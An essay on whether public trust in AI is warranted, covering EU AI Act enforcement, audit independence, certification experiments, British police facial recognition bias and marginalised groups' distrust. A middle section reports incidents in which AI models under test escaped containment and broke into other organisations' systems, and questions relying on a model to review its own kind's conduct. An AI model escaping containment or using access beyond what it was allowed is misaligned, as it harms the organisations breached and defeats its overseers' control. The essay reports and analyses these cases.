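In 2021 Knowles and Richards wrote that a regulatory system still had to be built. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that these rules cover transparency and risk reduction, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking them. By October the AI Office had begun asking developers about their security, whether they use outside evaluators and how they monitor people's use of their models, according to a speech by the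 Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

The EU therefore has written rules and an office with the power to punish, but as of early December 2026 it had not publicly punished anyone under these powers. The Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings against either.

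These powers also do little for people applying for loans or benefits, because the AI Office polices the developers of large models, and a bank's scoring program or a city's fraud model is usually a much smaller system built for one purpose. Other parts of the Act deal with uses such as credit scoring. A loan applicant who hears only that Europe now regulates AI could easily overestimate how well the law protects her from her bank.

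### What an audit must do to justify trust

Suppose an auditor reports that a bank's software treats men and women alike. This gives an applicant good reason to trust the software in that respect if the auditor was free to report otherwise, saw enough evidence to tell, and measured what the applicant cares about. It also matters whether the bank would have had to act on a bad result. If not, the applicant has learned how the software performed on one occasion, but not that anyone will protect her when it changes.

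The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

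An auditor whom an AI developer chooses and pays is under the same pressure as the first group. A company can also weaken a review by controlling what reaches the reviewers. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) criticize the board that Facebook set up to review its decisions on removing posts because, they say, Facebook determined which cases the board would see.

Dwork and Minow point out that a machine-learning program usually combines its data in ways that mean nothing to a human reader, so even experts with the full program might not be able to say why it reached a result. Auditors can still test the program on many cases, but they will learn only about the kinds of cases they try.

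An audit can also use the wrong standard. Amsterdam's corrected model did well on the city's own measure of fairness and badly on another. Knowles and Richards add that an auditor may certify one component when the public is worried about the whole process. The process can be unfair even if the component is sound, and it can be fair with a biased component if staff reliably correct for the bias.

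New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how an audit requirement can lack consequences. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use such tools in hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must show to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for when to suspect discrimination. The researchers suggest that this discretion may also explain the good results, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that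 the law doesn't apply. If so, good published audits are weak evidence about the tools that New York employers use.

Publicity can sometimes push companies to fix their systems, as a penalty would. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies that Gender Shades had named for misclassifying darker-skinned women. Error rates for these women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which Gender Shades had not tested, misclassified 31% of them. The comparison suggests that publicity mostly affects the companies named. Its effect also depends on the company having a reputation to lose among people who read such studies, and the supplier of a benefits agency's software rarely has one.

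When an audit is defective, people who don't know it will give the system trust it hasn't earned, and people who suspect it will distrust the auditor as well as the company. Dwork and Minow observe that outside review doesn't promote trust when people distrust the reviewers, and that disclosure can feed misunderstanding among people who are already distrustful. Checking auditors doesn't require an endless chain of further auditors, because a few auditors are easier to watch than thousands of companies, and someone can recheck a sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

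Dwork and Minow offer X-rays as a precedent. Public distrust led to demands for regulation, and people came to trust X-rays widely after professional training and safety standards were introduced. But regulation also ended some trust, and rightly. Into the 1950s, American shoe shops used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes, and many customers evidently trusted them. Regulation gave people a new reason to avoid those machines and better grounds for trusting X-rays in hospitals.

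### Whether certificates and regulation change trust

Experiments suggest that a certificate can raise trust, but not reliably. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. In the survey, labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The interviews suggested that labels eased worries about data protection more than worries about how well a system performs.

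*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found less support. Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, but trust increased among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Dwork and Minow's point about reviewers. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, although they understood these seals least.

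Neither study was designed to compare sound certificates with worthless ones, so they show that a certificate can persuade people, but not that it does so when it should. The stronger effect in high-stakes cases is therefore worrying, because a worthless certificate would do the most harm there.

Letting people take part in checking a system can reduce their trust in it. Dwork and Minow cite an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system came to trust it less, perhaps because they saw how often it was wrong. If so, taking part made their trust better match the system's accuracy.

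*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model because researchers can't easily assign people to live under different laws. In the model, users decide whether to trust AI, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to do the expensive work of checking. All three groups tend to copy whichever strategy is working best. Developers build safely and users trust them only if regulators have an incentive to do their job. Governments can create that incentive by rewarding good regulators, provided the AI is not too risky for users. Users can also create it by trusting AI only when regulators are effective, provided regulation doesn't cost too much.

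In this model, users help to improve a lax regulatory system by withholding trust from it. This result depends on users being able to tell good regulators from bad ones and to refuse to use AI. Subjects cannot refuse, so they would have to put pressure on regulators in other ways, such as voting, suing or protesting.

### Developers who report their own failures

Companies that develop AI also publish unwelcome findings about themselves. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic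 also encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not known about the access until Anthropic told them.

Both companies later published more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security as well as faults in its models' behaviour, and said the company planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it, and it came to light while staff were assembling material for METR. The company widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI published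 a technical report and commissioned an independent one. On 16 September it also announced a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave contrary to its intentions, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it.

Two months later California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds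 that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company calls its response "extensive and transparent" and says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

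### How much candour proves

Publishing a failure is evidence that a developer is honest to the extent that a dishonest one would have kept quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that when nobody outside knows of an incident, 90% of honest developers would publish it and 30% of dishonest ones would. Someone who initially thought a developer equally likely to be honest or dishonest should, after reading its report, put the chance that it is honest at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The report is much weaker evidence if the victim already knows and will probably speak out. Perhaps 85% of dishonest developers would then publish too, to get their own version out first, and the report would raise the chance only to about 51%.

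OpenAI's first disclosure is closer to the second case, since Hugging Face had discovered the attack. Anthropic's is closer to the first, because two of the organisations were unaware. But it was not entirely voluntary, since OpenAI's disclosure had made it likely that people would ask other developers the same question, and any of the affected organisations could have made the news public once Anthropic had told them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's later reports deserve some credit where they covered incidents that outsiders would not otherwise have found out about.

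A developer that chooses what to report, as OpenAI does under its voluntary scheme, can also give readers a false picture even when every report is accurate. California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may count incidents of different kinds or seriousness. But if OpenAI left out comparable cases, people who thought its published list was complete knew less about the scale of the problem than they realised.

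Anthropic's fourth incident raises a different doubt. The company admitted that its first search was inadequate and repeated it on a far larger scale, which is good evidence that it wanted to find out what had happened. But it had noticed none of these incidents until it went looking for them, which suggests that it had not been watching closely enough. In the larger search, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review. Anyone who relies on the finding that nothing else was as serious is therefore partly trusting a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. A review by METR is valuable because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgement alone, although METR too can examine only what it receives.

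Candour is therefore a much stronger reason to trust what a company says about its failures than to trust it to prevent them. The disclosures show that both companies had failed to contain models they knew could break into computer systems. Someone could reasonably believe Anthropic's reports and still distrust its containment, at least until there is evidence that the new safeguards work.

The absence of incident reports from other developers is no reason to trust them more. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, hidden them, or never looked for them. People who distrust only the companies that publish failures are treating the others as if they had none.

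### The price of candour

These events don't clearly show that regulators punish candour. Virkkunen said that the first European requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the AI Office wasn't questioning only companies that had disclosed incidents. California is suing over the attack, OpenAI's earlier assurances and its alleged failure to cooperate, not over its disclosure. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face could still have gone to the authorities. The lawsuit names OpenAI and not Anthropic, but their incidents differed too much in scale for this to show that the state rewards one kind of disclosure over another.

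Other developers may still conclude that it is better to disclose less. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's own admission about the 80 incidents, and the formal investigations reported in Europe would target two companies that had disclosed their own incidents. In the disclosure experiments, too, keeping quiet about AI use preserved the most trust as long as nobody found out.

A company that cared only about its own losses would disclose an incident if disclosure cost less than the expected cost of being exposed. If disclosure would cost it €10 million and exposure €40 million, it would disclose only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. The chance may be much lower for an incident that the victim hasn't noticed. The company would also prefer not to search its records for incidents, because it can't be caught concealing what it never found.

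Regulators can change this calculation by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and by requiring developers to search for incidents. They can also reduce penalties for those who disclose. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an inadvertent breach of the rules to a programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved an accident or a crime. That exception is important for AI, where outsiders may suffer the harm. California argues that governments, businesses and other users of connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A developer that reports promptly might fairly receive a smaller fine, but it should still have to compensate the organisations its models broke into.

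Compulsory reporting would make each report weaker evidence of honesty, since dishonest companies would have to file reports too. It would still be an improvement, because the public would get a fuller record of what went wrong, and companies that searched properly for problems would no longer look worse than those that didn't.

### Whether sanctions produce trust or only compliance

One objection is that penalties can make a company comply without making it trustworthy. On Baier's account, an applicant who expects fair treatment only because the bank fears a fine is relying on the fine rather than trusting the bank.

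Penalties can weaken the motives on which trust depends. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa and introduced a small fine in six of them for parents who collected their children late. More parents arrived late, and they kept doing so after the researchers removed the fine. The parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A wealthy developer could likewise come to see a fine for unsafe testing as the price of doing it. One study of day-care centres can't show how often this happens to companies, but it is a reason to doubt small fines in particular.

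The objection is right about the relationship between the applicant and the bank, but it doesn't defeat Knowles and Richards's account, which is mainly about the applicant's trust in the system of rules. She can trust that system in the full sense, because she depends on officials who have a duty to protect her and may or may not care about doing it well. If they enforce the rules only when reporters are watching, she has reason to distrust them, even though the bank currently complies.

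For many people subject to an agency's decisions, its compliance with the rules is worth more than trust in it. A claimant whose payments arrive on time and whose appeal gets a proper hearing has most of what the agency owes her, whatever its motives. Someone who follows Baier and denies that such an agency is trustworthy can still agree that the claimant is much better off than under a well-meaning agency that nobody checks.

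The difference between compliance and trustworthiness matters most where inspectors can't look or the rules don't apply. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during internal testing, and the AI Act exempts research. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents. If it doesn't, the threat of a European fine gave neither company a reason to test more carefully or report what went wrong, and the public has to judge both by what they did voluntarily.

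## The argument for distrust while harms remain unresolved

While rules and audits remain patchy, people still have to decide what attitude to take towards the AI that affects them. One answer, which Knowles, Richards and Kroeger found in the FAccT literature, is to distrust it until someone resolves its harms. They didn't set out the reasoning step by step, but it might run like this:

1. Some uses of AI harm certain groups of people.
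2. The people responsible for those uses know about the harm, or should know.
3. They have neither prevented the harm nor repaired it.
4. People may distrust those who disregard their vulnerability.
5. So it is appropriate to distrust the people responsible until they prevent or repair the harm.

This conclusion is narrower than "nobody should trust AI", because it applies only to those responsible for a harmful use. Premise 3 alone also doesn't show that premise 4 applies, because someone can fail to repair a harm without disregarding the people who suffer it. She may still be looking for a solution, for example. British police searches with facial recognition are a good test case, because journalists and officials have published a lot of evidence about what the software did and who knew about it.

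### What the police knew about their face searches

Police in the UK can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, provides the software as part of the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the department's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), a public measurement institute. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that searches put forward the wrong person 5.5% of the time for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

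The software therefore exposed Black and Asian people to a far higher risk of a mistaken match, but a mistaken match isn't yet a harm. Before the police act, a trained operator must compare the faces and an investigator must look for other evidence. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. A year later the police inspectorate found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. These cases are evidence of some harm, but they don't show how much of it fell on Black and Asian people.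 Premise 1 is easier to defend if it also covers uses that put certain groups at undue risk. This change doesn't weaken the argument, since distrust concerns what others are liable to do.

The harm is beyond doubt in the case of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which in the 2010s used averaged income figures to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) recounts that a Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, so it is better evidence about welfare agencies that automate decisions than about AI.

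The second premise is easy to establish for the British searches. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and uneven performance across racial groups. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The public learned of this only in December 2025, a week after the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney calls the late notice disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

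The Home Office deserves some credit for ordering the tests. The premise needs the words "or should know" because, without them, an agency could avoid the argument by never testing its software. British public authorities would struggle to claim ignorance anyway, because the law requires them to have due regard to equality in their work.

People could reasonably disagree about premise 3. When the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias, it ordered forces to raise the confidence threshold, which is the minimum resemblance required for the software to return a photograph as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the following month the council reversed the change.

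The police can argue in their defence that they also owe something to victims of crime. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 fewer produced a lead. Some of those leads would have pointed to the right suspect and others to an innocent lookalike, and the strength of the defence depends on the proportions. Someone who weighs one group's vulnerability against another's and decides against the first hasn't necessarily disregarded it. But people who take a risk to others seriously would normally tell the regulator about it and make sure that the remaining safeguards worked. The remaining safeguard here was human checking, and the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence, while others made too few enquiries before acting on one. It's fair to call that disregard, or at best carelessness about something the police had special reason to check.

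Officials have since done better. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm that it says shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. It also asked for the inspection that exposed the weak checks. It promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026).

A Black Londoner's distrust of these searches would have been fitting in October 2024, when the council lowered the threshold again, but nothing published about that decision could have justified the distrust until fourteen months later. When officials withhold their findings, people can get good evidence for distrust only after they needed it most.

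### What would resolve a harm

How long distrust should last depends on what counts as resolving the harm. If resolving it means that nobody suffers any harm, distrust will never end, because all police forces and welfare offices make mistakes, with or without AI. But people sensibly trust good hospitals that sometimes injure patients.

A milder standard is that the AI does less harm than the people it replaces. This is more useful for deciding whether to adopt a system than for deciding whether to stop distrusting those who run it. An agency with a very high error rate could halve it and still ignore everyone it wrongs. Total harm can also fall while one group does worse. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 50 people in each of two groups, and the software that replaces them wrongly investigates 10 people in one group and 70 in the other. The total falls from 100 to 80, but the second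 group has a new grievance because 20 more of its members are wrongly investigated.

Or a harm might count as resolved once there are working remedies, meaning that the people responsible look for harm, stop what causes it and compensate the injured, who can also start this process themselves. This idea suits the argument best, because premise 4 is about disregard, and people who take others' vulnerability seriously do these things. But remedies aren't enough by themselves. An agency that keeps making the same avoidable mistake, and pays compensation every time, is treating its victims as a running cost. The most defensible standard therefore combines the two ideas, so that a harm is resolved when those responsible have reduced it as far as reasonable care allows and the remaining victims have remedies that work. By that standard, the harm from the police searches was still unresolved in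 November 2026, when the inspectors reported continuing bias and the watchdog didn't yet exist.

Some critics think that no remedy would be enough. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the long-held view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate. If this is right, better software and compensation for mistakes would not address the main wrong. The argument from unresolved harms can't establish this view, which needs a separate argument that the police should not have such a power at all. If that argument succeeded, distrust would be appropriate for as long as they kept the power.

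### Marginalised people and "trustworthy" AI

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, give the fullest defence of the idea behind premise 4. They object that researchers treat trust as simply a belief about how trustworthy a system is, which makes anyone who distrusts a certified system look misinformed. They want to add a "conative" element, meaning the decisions and intentions that dispose a person to trust. These depend on what she stands to gain or lose, which she judges partly from her own life and partly from what has happened to people like her. Knowles and colleagues therefore think a person's readiness to trust would change if her circumstances did, whereas two influential papers in the field treat it as a stable personality trait.

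Knowles and colleagues draw on the sociologist Herbert Gans to explain why marginalised people might be unready to trust AI. In 1994 Gans listed ways in which better-off people benefit from the idea of an "undeserving" poor. It gives them someone to blame for social problems, for example, and gives employers a reserve of workers whose existence keeps wages down. Knowles and colleagues argue that AI now helps to create an undeserving digital underclass. When a fraud score picks out certain claimants, a neutral machine seems to have separated the deserving from the undeserving, and nobody else has to ask whether the welfare system is just. One of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that searched a wide range of government databases for likely benefit fraudsters and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. They also include in this underclass the badly paid workers who prepare the data on which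 AI depends. Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen, but Knowles and colleagues think those who benefit may be complicit unless they work to understand and dismantle the arrangement.

"Intersectional" in Knowles and colleagues' title refers to an idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw: people who belong to several marginalised groups can suffer more than the sum of what each group suffers. For example, a poor Black mother on welfare faces stereotypes that neither poor white men nor wealthy Black women face. Knowles and colleagues conclude that distrust is "warranted and healthy" when AI contributes to marginalisation and to structural violence, which is harm that social arrangements cause even when no one attacks anyone.

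The best point Knowles and colleagues make is that people who can't refuse an AI system put little market pressure on those who run it, and that some organisations may even gain from treating such people badly. A debt collector, for example, profits from its errors when it frightens people into paying money they don't owe.

The account is less convincing as a description of AI in general. Its main examples come from policing, prisons, welfare and insecure work, where institutions already sorted people into deserving and undeserving. These examples don't show that a typical program for translating text or reading medical scans helps to maintain an underclass, so anyone making the argument has to establish premise 1 for each use.

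Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how common this kind of distrust is, and call their discussion speculative. Surveys since then show a mixed pattern. In the American survey behind *From tools to thieves* (2025), women trusted AI less than men did, but non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted it more than white participants did. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research in which Black respondents tended to be more concerned that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. These findings could both be accurate, since the first concerns AI as a whole and the second a particular threat. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of chatbots, 33.3% of transgender respondents felt positive about them overall, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else. However, a lack of positive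 feeling isn't distrust, and 61.9% of the transgender respondents used a chatbot at least daily. These surveys are a reason not to assume that a marginalised person has this kind of distrust, or that it explains the public's doubts about AI, but they don't affect whether such distrust is warranted.

### How the usual measures could add to distrust

Knowles and colleagues also argue that the ways organisations practise accountability, transparency and fairness may "contribute to public distrust of AI". They propose a new aim for each.

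| Measure | What they object to | Their revised aim |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Experts assure other experts that a system follows agreed procedures | Stewardship and care for the people who are vulnerable to the system |
| Transparency | The public receives information that it can neither assess nor act on | Openness about what the organisation is still learning, and willingness to become vulnerable itself |
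| Fairness | Equal error rates make it look objective to sort people into deserving and undeserving | Humility about what AI can tell about a person, and use of AI to give people what they need |

Under accountability as stewardship, developers would start from a problem that the most vulnerable people have. They would listen to those people's values and worries, work with them until the problem was solved, and assess the whole solution with them before and after putting it into use. A bank taking this approach might begin by asking why people on irregular wages struggle to borrow, rather than how to predict defaults more cheaply.

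Transparency would mean publishing how the bank's understanding of possible harms was changing and who had informed it, so that members of the public could object and even reject the system. Banks use scores to protect themselves from borrowers who don't repay. Knowles and colleagues would have them also admit what they stand to lose by turning good borrowers away, and look for ways to reduce that harm. Fairness would require a humble lender to find out why an applicant had missed payments before treating the missed payments as a sign of her character. The empowering version would use the same data to identify people in difficulty and direct support to them.

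The paper acknowledges that consultation costs money and that many developers have no training in it. It suggests that projects could share panels of advisers, but adds that including people can also harm them, as when American researchers in the Tuskegee study left Black men with syphilis untreated in order to observe the disease. It also argues that the very idea that some people are undeserving is discriminatory, so no algorithm could apply it without bias. That is a fair criticism of a system that looks for "undeserving" claimants. The paper seems to overlook that the criticism fits lending less well, because a loan that someone can't repay may harm her too, and a bank can refuse it without thinking she deserves less than anyone else.

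It is also unproven that the usual measures increase distrust. Knowles and colleagues offer no experiment or survey that measures this effect, though it is plausible. If an agency wrongly stops a woman's benefits and she then reads that auditors have certified its software as fair, she may well conclude that the auditors don't care about people like her either. Most experiments on disclosures and certificates have recruited people with nothing personal at stake, so they don't show how she would react.

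### Unequal stakes

People with more money and security can more easily afford to take a chance on AI, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that relying on a system turns out well with probability *p* and brings a gain *G*, and otherwise brings a loss *L*. The expected result is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero, so that relying pays on average, only if

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

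Two people are considering an app that pays their bills automatically. If it works, each will save £100 in late fees. If it fails, the first will lose £100, which he can cover from his savings. The second has no savings, so a missed payment will lead to charges and arrears that cost her £900. His threshold for relying on the app is a 0.5 probability that it works (100/200), and hers is 0.9 (900/1,000). If the probability is 0.8, he gains £60 on average by using it and she loses £100. He should therefore rely on it and she should not, even though they have the same evidence about the same app.

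Knowles and colleagues take such cases to suggest that one person's distrust of an AI system may be as justified as another's trust in it, and hence that trustworthiness is at least partly subjective. But the calculation shows only that reliance would be imprudent for the second customer, not that distrust would be justified, and Knowles and colleagues later warn against confusing the two. She could consistently think that the app's makers are honest and good at their work, and that their occasional failures would harm her too much. High stakes can justify her in demanding more evidence before she trusts the app, but demanding more evidence isn't distrust either.

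Unequal stakes can still help make distrust appropriate, because they affect what the makers owe her. If a company settles for 80% accuracy because that suits its typical customer, knows how failures harm customers without savings, and does nothing about it, it is neglecting those customers. It could help them without making the app more accurate. If it reimbursed late charges quickly enough to cut her loss from £900 to £300, her threshold would fall to 0.75 and she would gain £20 on average by using the app. If the company could do this cheaply and doesn't, she has a reason to distrust it as well as a reason not to use the app.

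The formula also applies only if people lose nothing by declining. If the second person's only alternative is a human adviser who is right with probability 0.7, she would lose £200 on average with the adviser and £100 with the app, so the app is the better option. The formula is also a poor fit when one party gets the gain and another bears the loss. An innocent woman whose face resembles a suspect's gets almost nothing from a police search in which she turns up. If *G* is zero, the threshold is 1, so any search that could be wrong would be a bad bet for her personally. But her own expected gain or loss can't settle whether the police may impose this risk without asking her, because that depends on how great the public benefit is and how fairly they spread the risk.

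### Healthy distrust

In Luhmann's terms, the woman who resembles a suspect faces a danger rather than a risk. Paaßen and colleagues use his example of umbrellas to show how a danger can become a risk. Once umbrellas are common, someone who leaves hers at home takes a risk of getting wet. New knowledge and technology can turn dangers into risks, but only for people with the power to decide. Politicians who build a nuclear power station take a risk, while a family across the border, which has no say in the decision, faces a danger.

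If Luhmann was right to link trust to risk, an organisation that wants the trust of people subject to its AI should first give them a decision to make. Someone who can choose between software and a human assessor can sensibly ask whether to trust the software. But the choice would have to be real, and someone whose rent is due on Friday cannot wait nine months for a human assessment.

Paaßen and colleagues use the term "healthy distrust" for a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in its social setting, when that stance is appropriate. It is partly reasoned and partly emotional, and includes a feeling that something isn't right. It concerns how the system is used rather than the system itself, so it can be appropriate even when the system is certified. In the case of the health insurer with the certified risk score, they give two reasons for a customer's distrust besides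 the insurer's incentive to overestimate risk. She may know too little about how the score works, or it may be wrong to let a machine make such an important decision.

These reasons support different conclusions. The incentive is some evidence that the insurer will treat her badly, so it supports distrust. Her lack of knowledge supports withholding trust until she learns more. The belief that machines shouldn't make such decisions is an objection to the practice, and she could hold it even if she were certain the insurer would calculate every premium correctly. If the insurer went ahead without answering such objections, that might show disregard. Calling all three reasons "distrust" makes it easy to overlook that each would need a different response from the insurer.

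Paaßen and colleagues admit that their own idea overlaps with existing notions such as scepticism and vigilance, and that distrust must rest on trust in something else. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease, but a person with no medical training may have nothing comparable. White users of a face recognition program may never notice that they are trusting its makers to have trained it on faces like theirs, while Black users find out when it fails. Many people lack the time or knowledge to build a sound basis for distrust, so expecting everyone to be vigilant can further burden the people AI already harms most.

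They see particular force in the objection that healthy distrust could hold back useful AI, and they ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over it. They answer that, given the record of algorithmic discrimination and the constant stream of poorly justified proposals, delay is warranted for many current uses because it gives people time to deliberate. This is reasonable for a new use that nobody urgently needs, but it sets no end point. An agency can be expected to wait until it has reduced the harm as far as it reasonably can and put working remedies in place, but not until nobody feels uneasy. Unease that persists once those steps are taken will need some other justification.

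Calling distrust "healthy" also expresses approval without giving a test for when distrust is appropriate. The best test in the paper is whether a person's distrust is based on something related to what the technology does or is meant to do. A customer's distrust of the insurer's score passes if it is based on the company having repeatedly overcharged her, but not if it is based only on hearing that all computers are evil, however strongly she feels.

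### Whether past wrongs count against new systems

Knowles and colleagues say that people need no direct experience of biased AI to distrust it, because experience of callous institutions is reason enough. The obvious objection is that past wrongs don't justify distrusting every new system. A welfare agency may have changed its staff and methods, and a hospital that buys AI to read scans had no part in what the police did.

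The evidence on British facial recognition supports this reply up to a point. The live system that the Metropolitan Police uses to scan crowds runs on different software from the Police National Database. MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports that in tests of the live system, false positives were very rare and didn't vary significantly with race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Anyone who inferred from the database's bias that the live system is equally biased at those settings would be mistaken.

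But police can still use sound software unfairly. South Wales Police officers photograph people with a phone and check their faces using an algorithm called NeoFace, also the name of the software in those live tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan in 2025, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. There were only 271 scans that year, and the figures don't show why officers chose each person. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach. If officers did single out minorities, an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would not have prevented it.

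Whether past harm justifies distrust of a new use depends on how much the new use has in common with the old one. An agency with the same managers, the same targets and the same weak complaints procedure is likely to repeat its mistakes with new software, and the people it wronged have good evidence against it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes how each failed encounter pushes people's expectations in the same direction, until particular disappointments turn into general distrust. Generalizing in this way is sound as long as the encounters share a cause. Robodebt gave Australians good reason to be wary of the next automated debt scheme from the same department, but little reason to distrust a library's chatbot.

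Interviewees in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that distrust becomes a rational response when people repeatedly meet biased or unexplained outcomes. Unexplained outcomes are weaker grounds for distrust than biased ones, because an unexplained decision may be correct. But an agency that owes people reasons and repeatedly fails to provide them has little basis for objecting when people distrust it. If the agency has since reformed, their distrust is mistaken, but it remains justified until the agency shows them what has changed.

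### Distrust without the power to refuse

Paaßen and colleagues concede that people may have no way to act on their distrust. Employees may have to follow an AI system's results at work, and welfare claimants may have to submit to such a system when they apply. Telling these people that their distrust is appropriate could seem pointless.

Even so, a prisoner can rightly distrust a corrupt guard he can't avoid. But the argument would matter much less if distrust never changed anything, and groups can sometimes act where an individual has no choice. In 2020 South Africa began using a digital system to identify who was eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant. Applicants who distrusted the vetting could only avoid it by going without the money. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that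 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaigning movement, took the government to court. The High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, so applicants can't yet count on the ruling.

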